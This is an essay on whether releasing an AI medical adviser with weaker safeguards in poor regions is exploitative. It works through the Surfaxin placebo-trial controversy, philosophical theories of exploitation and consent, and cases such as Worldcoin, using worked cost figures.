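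Waiting can have advantages too, because AI models improve quickly. GPT-4o was already an old model when Agweyu and colleagues published their results, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. A developer could use this to dismiss any disappointing trial as out of date, but a good result is also weak evidence about the cheaper or newer model that the developer may substitute the following year. If the ministry keeps its graders, its comparison districts and a fixed set of questions in Hausa, it can repeat the test within weeks whenever the model changes.

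## Testing whether the arrangement is exploitative

Even if the ministry's trial shows that the adviser prevents serious errors, the developer could still be exploiting the patients it helps. Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them. This is easiest to recognise when the victims end up worse off, as slaves do, but people can also be exploited in a deal that benefits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gains from the sale, since she would otherwise have died, but the seller still exploits her because she ends up much worse off than she would have at a fair price.

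The ministry therefore needs some idea of what a fair deal would be, and comparing each side's gains won't provide one. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9 percent of the total gain, yet nobody would say that she exploits the seller. The same problem arises with the adviser. If avoiding a serious error is worth $1,000 to a family, a system that prevents four errors per 1,000 consultations is worth $4 a consultation to its users, and a developer that gains $0.50 gets only a ninth of the total. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out in *Exploitation in Clinical Research* that the weaker party usually gains more from an exploitative deal, because the stronger party loses little by walking away and can therefore drive a hard bargain.

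### The Surfaxin trial

Philosophers have tested their theories of exploitation on a drug trial that never ran as planned. Around 2001, Discovery Laboratories, a small Pennsylvania company, wanted to test its drug Surfaxin on premature babies with respiratory distress syndrome. These babies lack surfactant, a substance that lets the air sacs in the lungs open properly. Doctors can put a replacement into the lungs through a breathing tube, and babies often improve within minutes. The FDA had already approved four such replacements.

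A course of treatment cost between $1,079 and $2,440, and many hospitals in Latin America did not have it. The company planned to run its trial in such hospitals in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru or Mexico. It would give 325 babies Surfaxin and another 325 a placebo, which in earlier trials had usually been air. The company was also planning a European trial, in which every baby would get either Surfaxin or an approved drug.

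Lurie and Wolfe, who had led the campaign against the HIV trials, learned of the plan from internal FDA documents. In February 2001 they objected in Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study of Drug*. The FDA put the death rate among premature babies in these countries at 30 percent or more in the first 28 days. Lurie and Wolfe assumed that half of those deaths came from respiratory distress and that surfactant would prevent 34 percent of them. The number of babies who would die for lack of it was therefore

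325 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.34 ≈ 17

The estimate is rough. Its assumption about half the deaths is based on American hospitals in the years before surfactant, and the 34 percent comes from six trials whose combined result is compatible with anything from 16 to 48 percent. That range alone would put the number of deaths between about 8 and 23.

The company reasoned that babies in these hospitals didn't receive surfactant anyway, according to Public Citizen's *Description of Efforts to Redesign Surfactant (Surfaxin) Study in Latin America* (2007). Its president, Robert Capetola, said in remarks collected in California Healthline's *FDA Considers Placebo Tests on Latin American Infants* that babies in the trial would get better care than usual, because the company would donate ventilators and antibiotics. The trial could also bring an important drug to patients 18 months sooner. Capetola told Public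 Citizen that if Surfaxin worked, the company would supply it at a very low cost for ten years in the countries that took part.

If Surfaxin was as good as the approved drugs, the placebo trial would save about 17 of the babies who received it, compared with no trial at all. Giving the other 325 babies an approved drug, as in the European design, would save about 17 more. Both sides could use these figures, one comparing the placebo trial with no trial and the other comparing it with the European design.

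At American wholesale prices, treating the placebo group would have cost between $350,000 and $790,000, or roughly $20,000 to $50,000 for each death avoided. Few Bolivian hospitals could have paid that, but cost doesn't seem to have been the company's main reason for using a placebo. When Capetola spoke to Public Citizen, he had already added a third group of babies who would get an approved drug, but he still wanted the placebo group. It is usually easier for a company to show that its drug works better than a placebo than to show that it works as well as a good competitor.

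FDA officials worried that a comparison with an approved drug might be hard to interpret because earlier surfactant trials had given inconsistent results. Lurie and Wolfe replied that, apart from one tiny study, every estimate in the six trials favoured surfactant. The FDA had also approved a rival product in 1998 based on comparisons with an existing surfactant. Even Wertheimer, who disliked the "derisive language of exploitation", saw no scientific rationale for the placebo.

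The defence was weaker than it had been for the HIV trials in two other ways. The HIV researchers were looking for a treatment for poor countries, whereas Discovery expected to sell Surfaxin mainly in rich ones. In 1999 Latin America accounted for 7 percent of the world's drug sales, and North America and Europe for 67 percent. The company also could not say that the better treatment was impossible to deliver, because the babies would already have breathing tubes and doctors would be giving Surfaxin through the tubes of half of them.

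The FDA acknowledged in its documents that a placebo trial of this kind "is considered unethical in the USA". It nevertheless discussed the plan at a staff meeting entitled "Use of placebo-controls in life threatening diseases: is the developing world the answer?" and, according to CBS News' *Medicine vs. Morality* (2001), had encouraged the design. Research ethicists now use the term "ethics dumping" for research done abroad, under weaker rules, that would not be allowed at home. Less than six weeks after the letter, the company gave way, and Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001) announced that every baby would now get an active drug.

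Accounts of what happened next disagree. McGuinness (2023), in *The Surfaxin Trial and the Ethics of Exploitation in Global Clinical Research*, writes that the company abandoned Latin America and ran the trial in the United States. He thinks the original design should have been allowed. If the redesigned trial went ahead in Latin America, the critics won treatment for twice as many babies. If it moved, half the babies lost treatment they would have received under the original design, and some may have died as a result.

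### What makes a deal unfair

Wertheimer called deals like the hiker's "mutually advantageous and consensual exploitation". His test compares the actual terms with those of a hypothetical competitive market, in which neither side can use the other's ignorance or special desperation. John Locke had already argued that if an anchor normally sells for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. In one of Wertheimer's examples, the only available surgeon charges a dying patient twice his normal fee. The surgeon exploits her, but he wouldn't if he charged his normal fee, even though she would need the operation just as badly.

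On this account, a developer doesn't exploit the districts merely by working where doctors are scarce. Wertheimer distinguished between taking unfair advantage of someone and taking advantage of an unfairness that someone has suffered. Suppose a firm unjustly sacks a lawyer who earned $150,000, and a college then hires him to teach for $30,000. The college benefits from the injustice, but if it pays him what it pays other teachers, it doesn't treat him unfairly.

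According to Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, the philosopher Ruth Sample thinks this standard is too conservative. A perfectly competitive market can still offer very little to people who have nothing to bargain with. Wenner's *Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements* (2014) describes how this happens in medical research. Many poor communities want the resources a trial brings, so they compete to host it at the lowest cost to the sponsor. A market with many such communities could easily have produced the original Surfaxin design.

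Sample and Jeremy Snyder start from need instead. They argue that we should respect people's value as human beings, which gives us a reason to help when their basic needs are unmet. An exploiter treats the unmet need as a chance to profit. This describes the Surfaxin plan well, since the company chose hospitals where babies had no surfactant and then proposed to leave half the babies without it. Andrew Siegel gives a related account in a 2008 book on the case, which DeGrazia reviewed in *Exploitation and Developing Countries*. Siegel holds that sponsors exploit people when they try to benefit from conditions they have a duty to improve. He also warns the sponsors' critics that they share this duty.

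Whether a deal meets people's needs doesn't always show whether it is fair. Two very poor traders can deal fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs, and someone can cheat a rich man over the price of his yacht. It is also unclear how much of a seller's need a buyer must meet. A person who buys an apple from a poor stallholder surely doesn't have to feed her for the rest of the day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people might take reckless risks if others always had to meet the needs that resulted, though this hardly applies to premature babies or to villages without a doctor.

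Other philosophers think exploitation depends on how the weaker party became weak. Hillel Steiner argues that a deal is exploitative when an earlier injustice lets one side gain more from it, and makes the other gain less, than they otherwise would have. On his view, a wage of $2 an hour is exploitative if somebody unjustly took away the worker's other options, but not if his skills are simply worth little. The economist John Roemer considers a group exploited if withdrawing with its fair share of society's assets would make it better off and the group that dominates it worse off. Thomas Pogge, another contributor to the 2008 book, partly blames drug companies for the global injustice that makes poor patients easy to recruit.

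This explains how a normal market price can be unfair, since the market may rest on theft or conquest. It explains the hiker's case less well. If she got lost through her own carelessness, nobody wronged her before she met the man with the water, yet he still seems to exploit her.

### Ten cents or five dollars

The theories are easier to compare with figures. Suppose again that the adviser makes 8 serious errors per 1,000 consultations, compared with 12 under present care, and that full safeguards would lower the rate to 5. The developer gains $0.50 a consultation from the ministry's fee and the value of the data. Now suppose that full safeguards cost either $0.10 or $5 a consultation. They avert 3 errors per 1,000, so the cost of averting one is

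$0.10 × 1,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $33, or

$5 × 1,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $1,667

If one serious error in fifty leads to a death, the safeguards cost about $1,700 per life saved in the cheap case and $83,000 in the expensive one. RotaShield, at about $47,000 per life, already looked like bad value for a poor country. A ministry with $5 to spend per consultation could probably save more people with vaccines or nurses.

| Where the account locates the wrong | Safeguards cost $0.10 | Safeguards cost $5 |
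|---|---|---|
| Terms worse than a competitive market would give (Wertheimer) | Exploitative | Not exploitative |
| Profit from a need left unmet (Sample, Snyder) | Exploitative | Depends on what the developer does with its $0.50 |
| Gain from an earlier injustice (Steiner, Roemer) | Depends on why the districts are poor | Depends on why the districts are poor |

In the ten-cent case, a competitor could offer the safer adviser, still make $0.40 a consultation and win the contract. The developer can leave the safeguards out only because the ministry has no other supplier. It also fails by the standard of need, because it profits from sick people while declining to spend a fifth of that profit on protecting them.

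Full safeguards cost $5 per consultation, and any competitor that supplied them would lose $4.50 each time, so by Wertheimer's test it is not exploitative for the developer to leave them out. But the nurse phone line may still be affordable. If its five nurses cost $200 a day in total, that is one cent for each of the adviser's 20,000 daily consultations, or $5 for each of the 40 errors they would avert. If the developer can afford the nurses, the cost of the full package is no excuse for leaving them out.

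The accounts based on injustice imply the same verdict at both prices, which is hard to accept. If the developer withheld a ten-cent safeguard from a remote settlement in a rich country, whose residents had moved there freely and always been treated fairly, this would not count as exploitation on Steiner's account. These accounts are still useful because they give the ministry a reason to ask whether the $5 is a real cost or a price that the developer has set itself.

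A developer can treat its first users unfairly even if it gains nothing because the pilot loses money. DeGrazia imagines a university that recruits a nearly illiterate basketball player to attract donations and then does little to educate him. He thinks the university has exploited the student even if the donations never arrive. Wertheimer would call this only an attempt at exploitation, but on either view the student can be treated unfairly before the university gains anything.

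### The non-worseness claim

The developer has a more basic reply. Nobody could have complained if it had ignored these districts, so how can it be wrong to help them a little? Wertheimer named the principle behind this reply the non-worseness claim: a voluntary exchange that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no exchange at all. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, sets out the argument, which applies to the adviser as follows:

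1. The developer may stay away and leave the districts with present care.
2. Releasing the adviser with lower safeguards is better for the patients than staying away, and worse for nobody.
3. If one option is permissible, any option that is morally better is permissible too.
4. The developer may therefore release the adviser with lower safeguards.

If the argument works, it works even when the missing safeguards cost only ten cents.

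Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who has defended sweatshops, is the best-known advocate of the argument that it is odd to condemn a factory owner who gives poor workers something, but not the many people in rich countries who give them nothing. A post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians makes the same comparison and recalls the economist Joan Robinson, who thought exploitation by capitalists was nothing compared with "the misery of not being exploited at all". Similarly, hundreds of companies could have built a health adviser in Hausa, but no one criticizes those that didn't. If critics attack only the company that builds one, they will discourage others from doing so.

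One can resist the argument by denying its first step. As the same post points out, the lesson may be that neglect is worse than people think. Jennifer Hawkins, who edited the 2008 book with Ezekiel Emanuel, argues along these lines that researchers have the ordinary duty to help when rescue is easy. A researcher standing beside a dying baby with the drug within reach may not withhold it unless an important research aim requires a placebo and the community is likely to benefit. A developer already running a safer adviser elsewhere is in a somewhat similar position. But the duty to rescue can't apply to every company and every poor district, so the first step is often true.

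An example from the philosopher Joe Horton undermines step 3. Two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and anyone who goes in to save them will lose both arms. A passer-by may stay outside, because the sacrifice is too great to demand. He may also go in and save both. But he may not go in and save only one child when he could save the other without further harm to himself. Saving only one is therefore wrong, even though it is better than saving neither, which is permissible.

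Wertheimer, Sample and others accept a duty with the same structure. The developer doesn't have to deal with the districts, but if it does, it must deal fairly. Ferguson finds this puzzling. If the patients' interests are strong enough to give them a right to a fair release, they should also give them a right to some release, since no release would be even worse for them. Horton's example suggests a reply, which is that a duty depends on the sacrifice it requires as well as on what others stand to gain. Building an adviser for the districts may cost millions of dollars. Once the developer has built it, adding full safeguards at ten cents a consultation is almost as small a sacrifice as saving the second child. At $5 a consultation, the safeguards are another large sacrifice, and the reply is much weaker.

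If the passer-by is willing to save only one child, he should save both children rather than stay outside. Likewise, a ministry that discovers a missing ten-cent safeguard should demand it before considering sending the developer away.

Step 2 also needs checking, because a release can benefit its users but harm others, such as patients at a clinic that loses its funding because the adviser looks cheaper. Ferguson would skip all these steps, because he argues that valid consent removes the wrong of an unfair deal. On his view, people can give up their claim to better terms, just as they can give things away. How much this argument helps the developer depends on who consents for a sick child.

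### Whether forbidding the deal would help

Even if the developer is acting wrongly, the ministry may have reason to let it proceed. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, David Faraci argues, using the case of sweatshops, that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. Wertheimer defended a similar rule for research, that others should not block an unfair deal if it serves the weaker party's interests, harms no outsider, and rests on a voluntary and informed choice. He limited this rule to people who might interfere, and held that investigators still ought not to exploit anyone.

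Rules made to protect people can also harm them. Wertheimer's example is a proposal to make airlines seat every infant in a separate child restraint. Infants would have been safer on planes, but some parents would have driven to avoid buying an extra ticket, and researchers estimated that more infants would have died as a result. Similarly, Jansen notes in *Struggling with the Dilemma of Exploitation in the Developing World* that banning placebo groups could make research in poor countries too expensive and deprive them of its benefits.

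Wenner replies that this objection works only against rules that bind one community at a time. If a single ministry demands better terms, the developer can go to the country next door, but it has nowhere cheaper to go if every ministry demands them, just as a minimum wage stops workers from undercutting one another. Poor countries may struggle to enforce such an agreement themselves, but American and European regulators could refuse to accept evidence from trials with unfair terms. The FDA had this power over Discovery because the company wanted the agency to accept its data.

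Whether a common rule helps again depends on the cost. If every ministry required the ten-cent safeguards, the developer would still gain $0.40 a consultation, so it would have good reason to stay. If they all required the $5 safeguards, it would leave, and the districts would go back to 12 errors per 1,000. Richard Arneson, another contributor to the 2008 book, recommends regulating to improve the terms for poor people, up to the point where the losses from deals that no longer happen exceed the gains.

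The ministry has to find that point without knowing the developer's costs, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. Discovery had defended its placebo group as ethical and necessary for speed, but within weeks of the first bad headlines it promised every baby an active drug. A ministry shouldn't assume that a company will leave just because it threatens to. It can ask for an itemised cost of each missing safeguard and invite a competitor or a university to check the figures.

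### Signs of exploitation

A developer that honestly adapts its system to a poor setting may leave out the same safeguards as one that exploits the setting, and both will go where care is missing. The ministry can learn more from three facts about the arrangement.

The most important question is whether the safer version was affordable. On most theories of exploitation, a missing ten-cent safeguard is strong evidence that the arrangement is exploitative, while a missing $5 safeguard is weak evidence. The relevant cost is what the safeguard would add to the work the developer is already doing in the district. In the Surfaxin trial, doctors would already have been treating the babies through breathing tubes, so the extra cost was the drug.

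The ministry should also ask where the developer means to sell the product, since Discovery's choice of market weakened its defence. But intending to sell in rich countries doesn't prove exploitation. Wertheimer imagined an American company that tests a new diabetes drug in India, where many patients have never had treatment, and means to sell it only in rich countries. If the company compensates the participants well or goes on treating them after the trial, it is hard to say how it has wronged them. Selling the adviser in both Kano and Ohio harms nobody in Kano. The ministry should worry if the developer plans to fix the faults that Kano's patients reveal and then sell the corrected version only in Ohio.

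Finally, the ministry should find out who gets the data and the evidence that the system works. The users' conversations may be worth more to the developer than the ministry's fee, because they show where the model fails with real patients. A successful pilot can also persuade regulators and investors in other countries. If the developer keeps the conversations, publishes only the good results and ends the service once it has enough data, the patients have mainly been test subjects. If the ministry can use the records to check the system and can pass them to another supplier, it depends much less on the developer.

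### Regulatory arbitrage in AI

Critics often accuse AI companies of regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a place with weaker rules. In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, Xu (2026) warns that developers may release risky diagnostic models in countries with little oversight, leaving poor patients to bear the harm from invented medical advice. Xu cites substandard drugs and unvalidated medical devices as precedents, but no AI product. Xu also thinks that exporting rich countries' liability rules unchanged could keep useful tools away from places with the fewest doctors.

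Worldcoin is a well-documented case from outside medicine. The company, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped found, scans people's irises to give each person a unique digital identity. In 2022 the journalists Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported in MIT Technology Review that it had recruited many of its first half a million test users in poorer countries, including Kenya, Sudan and Indonesia. Its representatives offered people small gifts or promised them cryptocurrency. The company used the scans to train its software, and Guo and Renaldi found that it had failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. Kenya suspended the scanning in 2023. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the company to delete the data, as it was opening its service in American cities.

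Two of the signs count heavily against Worldcoin: it kept the data, and it used test users in poor countries to improve a product it meant to sell worldwide. It could also have afforded the main missing safeguard, a clear explanation in a language people understood. But the case isn't pure arbitrage. The company also tested its device in Norway, and it kept its currency out of the United States largely because of uncertainty about cryptocurrency law, which has little to do with AI safety.

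Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk, a Chinese facial-recognition company, raises a similar concern about data. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that the government would let the company use Zimbabweans' faces to make its software better at recognising dark skin. It is unclear how much data the government handed over, so the agreement is mainly evidence of what the company wanted.

The same accusation could be made about the AI tool at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, because an American company paid for a study of its model on Kenyan patients and can cite the results to customers anywhere. The charge is much weaker here because Penda built the tool for its own clinics, trained officers remained in charge of each patient, and researchers led from a Kenyan institute ran the later trial and published an inconclusive result. It also isn't clear that American rules would have been stricter. Xu explains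 that the FDA exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its advice, but argues that language models don't really meet this condition, because their stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. If Xu is right, American patients have a gap in their protection too.

*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh. The experts described a wider pattern in which companies take data and cultural knowledge without meaningful consent, and local people have little control over systems designed abroad. These are the views of a small group and don't establish what any particular company did, but they suggest why a ministry might distrust a developer that offers its adviser for free.

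In the Surfaxin case, Discovery wanted to test a drug on poor babies and sell it mainly to the rich. The review that Susanto and colleagues cited suggests that medical AI developers have more often done the reverse, testing their systems mostly on well-served patients and then releasing them to people on whom nobody had tested them. A developer that runs a careful trial in Hausa may look more like Discovery than one that skips the trial, because it visibly experiments on poor patients. If the ministry judges by appearances, it could punish the more responsible developer.

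## Who must consent, and who may decide for others

Ferguson argued that people can give up their claim to better terms, so the developer could say that anyone who uses the adviser has accepted its lower standard. But the user is often a mother deciding for her child, and the ministry decides for millions of people who never see the contract.

### What each permission covers

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki lets researchers consult a person's family or community leaders, but forbids them to enrol a competent adult who hasn't freely agreed. Ethics committees must also approve the study, and no country's law may reduce the Declaration's protections. Withholding any of these permissions can therefore block the research, and none can replace another. The same division of authority makes sense for the adviser.

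| Who agrees | What they can permit | What they can't permit |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Risks to herself and the use of her own words as data | Risks to her neighbours |
| A parent | Risks that are worth taking for the child's sake | Giving up the child's protection for someone else's benefit |
| A community | A pilot in its villages and risks that its members share | Enrolling an adult who hasn't agreed |
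| A state | Public funding, sale within its borders and a link to its clinics | Research on competent adults without their consent |

The limit on what parents may consent to for their children matters most for Ferguson's argument. Under the Declaration, researchers may include people who can't consent only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden. A mother can reasonably use an adviser that makes fewer serious errors than present care, but leaving out a ten-cent safeguard saves the developer money and does nothing for her child. Even if an adult can waive her own claim to that safeguard, a mother has no authority to waive her child's. She may still use the adviser because it is the best option available, but the developer can't treat her choice as the child's consent to go without the safeguard. Many of the adviser's emergencies will involve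 sick children, so Ferguson's argument helps the developer very little.

### What to tell a user

Researchers must tell participants about a study's aims, risks and expected benefits, who is paying for it, any conflicts of interest, what will happen to their private information, and what help they will get if the research harms them. They must use plain language and make sure people have understood before asking them to agree. A mother calling about a feverish child can't listen to all that. Even a one-minute message would take the adviser's 20,000 daily callers more than 330 hours in total, and some would hang up.

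The ministry therefore has to choose what to tell the caller first, and a sensible test is whether a fact could change what she does. She needs to know that she is talking to a machine, that no nurse checks its answers, that it is sometimes wrong, and which symptoms mean she should go to a clinic whatever it tells her. A short message in Hausa can cover these points. The ministry can explain the rest on the radio and at village meetings before the service opens.

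The village meeting is a better time than the emergency call to tell her that people in rich countries get a safer version. She can't use that version, so hearing about it during the call won't help her decide what to do tonight, and it might frighten her into going back to the drug shop. But if the developer hides the difference, the people who bear the extra risk can't object to it. The ministry should get the same information much earlier, in writing and with figures.

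An honest warning also depends on testing. If nobody has tested the adviser in Hausa, the developer can only tell users that its error rate in Hausa is unknown. People can consent to an unknown risk, as the first participants in a drug trial do, but their consent is not evidence that the risk is reasonable.

Vina Vaswani, a doctor who trains researchers in ethics, points out in the Fogarty International Center's *The Ethical Use of AI Tools in Global Health Research* (2026) that doctors may be unable to explain how an AI system reached its answer. The article then raises the question of whether participants can give informed consent. The lack of an explanation does not rule out consent in general. Few patients know how an anaesthetic works, but they can still agree to surgery if they know what is likely to happen to them. The system's opacity is a bigger problem for the doctor, who may not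 notice when an answer is wrong.

### Having no other choice

Critics of research in poor countries often say that desperate people can't consent freely. That claim can mean several things, and not all of them make consent invalid.

Coercion is a threat to make someone worse off unless she agrees. A clinic would coerce a mother if it refused to vaccinate her child until she signed up for the adviser. Undue inducement is an offer so tempting that someone stops weighing the risks, such as a month's wages for trying an untested system on her baby. A mother who simply lacks options has one choice that is much better than the others, which is neither coercion nor undue inducement.

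Coercion invalidates consent, and undue inducement makes it doubtful, but a lack of options does neither by itself. A patient with a burst appendix has no real alternative to surgery, yet her consent is valid, and refusing to operate because she was desperate would be cruel. If need invalidated consent, people with the fewest options would lose the right to choose the best one available.

Her consent is weak evidence that the adviser is good enough, though. Present care results in 12 serious errors per 1,000 consultations, so a well-informed mother would choose the adviser whether it made 8 or 11. Like the hiker who agreed to pay $1,000 for water in the desert, she would accept because the alternative is worse. The ministry therefore can't use her agreement to tell whether the developer did its best or accepted more errors to save ten cents.

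It also matters how she came to have so few options. If the ministry closes a clinic to push people towards the phone service, its offer is close to a threat. The Declaration warns researchers about participants who depend on them or may agree under duress, and requires someone independent to ask for consent in such cases. For the adviser, this means that a nurse paid by the project shouldn't sign people up. Patients who refuse must receive the same ordinary care as before.

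### Why responsibility stays with the developer

Paragraph 9 of the Declaration places responsibility for protecting participants on doctors and other researchers, "never with the research participants, even though they have given consent". There are good reasons for this rule, though the paragraph doesn't state them.

Consenting to a risk doesn't make people responsible for controlling it. Bus passengers know that buses sometimes crash, but the bus company is still responsible for the brakes. A mother using an AI health adviser sees only the answer she gets, while the developer can look at thousands and notice repeated advice to wait when a child can't drink. If her consent made her responsible, the developer would have less reason to look for such errors, and nobody else would be able to.

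One could object that adults are free to take risks, as mountaineers do, and that a user who ignores a clear warning is partly to blame. Paragraph 9 is compatible with that. A man who ignores the adviser's instruction to go to hospital may be partly at fault, but the developer must still find out whether many other people misunderstand the same instruction.

The Declaration applies to research, and the World Medical Association wants every person and organisation involved in research to follow its principles, so a company can't avoid them by employing no doctors. The reasoning applies equally when the adviser is a routine service, because the developer can still find and fix its faults. Clicking "I accept the risks" shows at most that the user had a chance to read about them.

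### Systems that people can't see or refuse

At a clinic with a tool like Penda's, the patient talks to a clinical officer and may never learn that an AI model has processed the notes, in which case she can't refuse it. Even if the officer tells her, she may have to leave the clinic to refuse, since every officer there might use the tool.

The European Union's rules for testing high-risk AI on people offer a partial solution. Under Article 61 of the AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, participants must be told how to have the system's predictions or decisions reversed or disregarded. The Act's *Recital 141* adds that this must be possible in practice. This right would work for a tool like Penda's, because the officer could ignore the tool. But with the phone adviser, nobody can reverse the advice once a mother has kept a dangerously ill child at home overnight, so a right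 to reversal can't make up for a lack of testing beforehand.

Scale also weakens consent. If a million people use the adviser and 95 percent understand the warning in its opening message, the other 50,000 rely on a system whose limits they don't understand. A researcher in a small trial could explain again or leave those people out, but a phone service can't. The ministry should therefore require an adviser that is acceptably safe even for someone who ignores the warning.

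Developers may also want to reuse the conversations to train new models. Shaw et al. (2024) describe a 2022 meeting in Cape Town where 87 ethicists, researchers, officials and others from 31 countries discussed research on AI for health. Participants widely recognised that asking every person for explicit consent might hold back AI that relies on reusing old health records. Some suggested that communities could oversee such uses instead, but nobody had worked out the details. One presentation on five African countries concluded that data still can't leave some of them without individual consent.

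The adviser can easily ask for consent because the user is already on the phone. *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) reports that the African Academy of Sciences has recommended tiered consent, in which people choose from a list of possible uses of their data. A caller could accept the advice and press a key to keep her words out of training, and that choice should not affect the advice she gets.

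Communities have a stronger claim to a say when one person's data affects others. In another case from Cape Town, researchers planned to record people's tribe, clan or religion in several countries to check whether an algorithm was biased against any group. Some members of these groups might want to be included, while others might not. According to Shaw et al., collecting information about race and tribe is also illegal in some countries, including South Africa and Rwanda. Individual consent isn't enough because what researchers learn about a clan can affect members who never took part.

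A community rarely has a single opinion, and the people who speak for it may not be the ones at risk. A council of older men could approve an AI adviser on pregnancy without asking any pregnant women. If a village refuses to host a pilot at its clinic, the ministry should accept that. But the refusal is a weaker reason to stop a woman in the village from calling the adviser herself.

### The charge of paternalism

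Suppose the ministry approves the adviser, and campaigners in the developer's home country try to stop the release. The ministry can reply that, unlike the campaigners, it answers to the people who will live with the result. If blocking the adviser is a mistake, no campaigner will lose a child because of bad advice from a drug shop. This is the sovereignty argument, and Mbidde had something like it in mind when he accused critics of the HIV trials of ethical imperialism.

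A remark in the Fogarty International Center's article shows why host countries find such criticism irritating. Cheryl Macpherson, who also runs research-ethics training, thinks poorer countries are more vulnerable to misuse of AI because they may be keener to benefit and "more willing to take that leap". She may be right that eagerness makes people easier to mislead. But eagerness can also be a sound judgement by people who have more to gain, as it would have been in a country where rotavirus killed many people.

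Still, overriding a ministry is less clearly paternalistic than overriding an individual. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good, but a minister who approves a bad adviser is mostly risking other people's children. Her decision deserves deference only to the extent that she represents them. Outsiders can also object without forbidding the ministry anything. When the Harvard committee rejected a placebo group in Thailand, it was deciding what its own researchers could do. This is one reason to require approval in both countries. But if the developer is the only supplier, a refusal by its home regulator has the same effect on the districts as a ban.

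Peter Lurie had a different reply to the appeal to local approval. *Crucial Data Ignored in Justifying Placebo Studies*, a Public Citizen press release about his and Wolfe's 1997 article, reports that the US health agencies said they relied heavily on "local support and approval". Lurie answered that if local scientists supported the trials, it may have been because they faced the wrong choice, between a placebo trial and no trial. The release also quotes an internal CDC memo from January 1995, which said that despite detailed discussions, some Ivorian doctors working on the CDC's project in Ivory Coast, and several of its important Ivorian collaborators, were uncomfortable with using a placebo. The memo shows that local support was less solid than the agencies had implied, but not that most Ivorian doctors objected. Public Citizen, which chose the passage, was a party to the dispute.

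Lurie's reply is attractive because it doesn't accuse the host scientists of bad judgement. They may have been right to prefer a placebo trial to nothing, and the fault would lie with whoever didn't offer them the better option. Lallemant's trial showed that there was a better option in Thailand.

But Lurie's reply can explain away any approval. According to David Ho, African researchers had designed the trials themselves, and they would deny that anyone had restricted their choice. The reply works only if the sponsor could have offered something better. For the adviser, it is strong if the missing safeguards cost ten cents a consultation and weak if they cost $5.

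Outsiders who take both arguments seriously should seek more options for the ministry before trying to veto its choice. They could press the developer to quote prices for the adviser alone, the adviser with a nurse phone line, and the adviser with full safeguards. If the ministry then picks the cheapest because it would rather spend the difference on vaccines, outsiders have little justification for overruling it. But if the ministry was offered only one contract, its approval shows only that it prefers the adviser to current care.

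### When a ministry's approval counts

A ministry's approval means little if nobody there can judge the evidence. Shaw et al. cite research from South Africa in which ethics committee members varied in how well they understood the rules on sharing large health datasets. They also cite a study that found American committees underprepared for AI research, so the weakness isn't limited to poor countries. In some places, ethics rules don't cover companies' research. Participants in Cape Town agreed that committees also differ in their power to ask whether a health problem needs an AI system.

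A ministry can get expertise from outside, and Shaw et al. suggest that committees consult outside specialists when a project requires them, instead of each recruiting its own. The power to refuse a product is harder to get this way. A ministry's record can help show whether it has that power, because it may have turned down or withdrawn a product that a donor or a large company wanted. If it never has, its approval of the adviser is weak evidence that the adviser is any good.

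Donors and vendors can also compromise a ministry's independence. The Declaration requires ethics committees to have enough independence and authority to resist undue influence from researchers and sponsors. A ministry may find it hard to refuse the adviser if the donor funding the adviser also pays for half the country's clinics. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues report that foreign technology companies give African governments free AI systems in exchange for access to citizens' data. A government that makes such a deal gains from it, so it is no longer an impartial judge of the risks to its citizens.

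According to Shaw et al., Kenya's data protection law requires internationally funded projects to have a local lead researcher who is accountable for how the project shares and uses data. That person may still depend on the foreign grant for a salary. Publishing the contract would do more for accountability, especially if it lists everything the ministry and its officials receive.

Finally, the ministry may not represent the people at risk. Its officials probably live in the capital and have access to doctors. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a military one, but it can still neglect a remote minority that speaks another language. The Declaration requires an ethics committee to know local circumstances and include at least one member of the public, but that member could be a retired civil servant from the capital. The approval would carry much more weight if mothers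 and health workers from the districts had sat on the panel with the power to delay the release.

If the ministry fails these checks, the developer can rely less on its approval and should be able to defend the release as if a competent and independent regulator were examining it. The ministry's failure doesn't by itself justify letting foreigners decide instead. A regulator in Brussels or Washington doesn't represent the villages either, and probably has fewer staff who speak Hausa.

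### What people in host countries say

*Developing a Responsible AI Framework for Healthcare in Low Resource Countries* (Neupane and Mishra, 2025) reports a survey of 85 people in Nepal and Ghana, mostly health workers, along with IT staff, regulators and academics. Most expected AI to improve patient care, but 61 percent wanted strict rules for it, 15 percent wanted moderate ones, and nobody wanted no rules at all. This gives little support to an assumption often made in arguments about paternalism, that people in poor countries want looser rules than their foreign defenders do.

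This is some evidence against the idea that strict standards are a foreign imposition. But the survey is small, and it is unclear how Neupane and Mishra chose the respondents. Someone can also favour strict rules in general and still want the adviser in a district without a doctor. The problems respondents raised most often were health workers' poor understanding of AI (65 percent), weak infrastructure (58 percent) and a lack of money for research (52 percent). A strict rule on its own would not remove any of these obstacles to using AI well.

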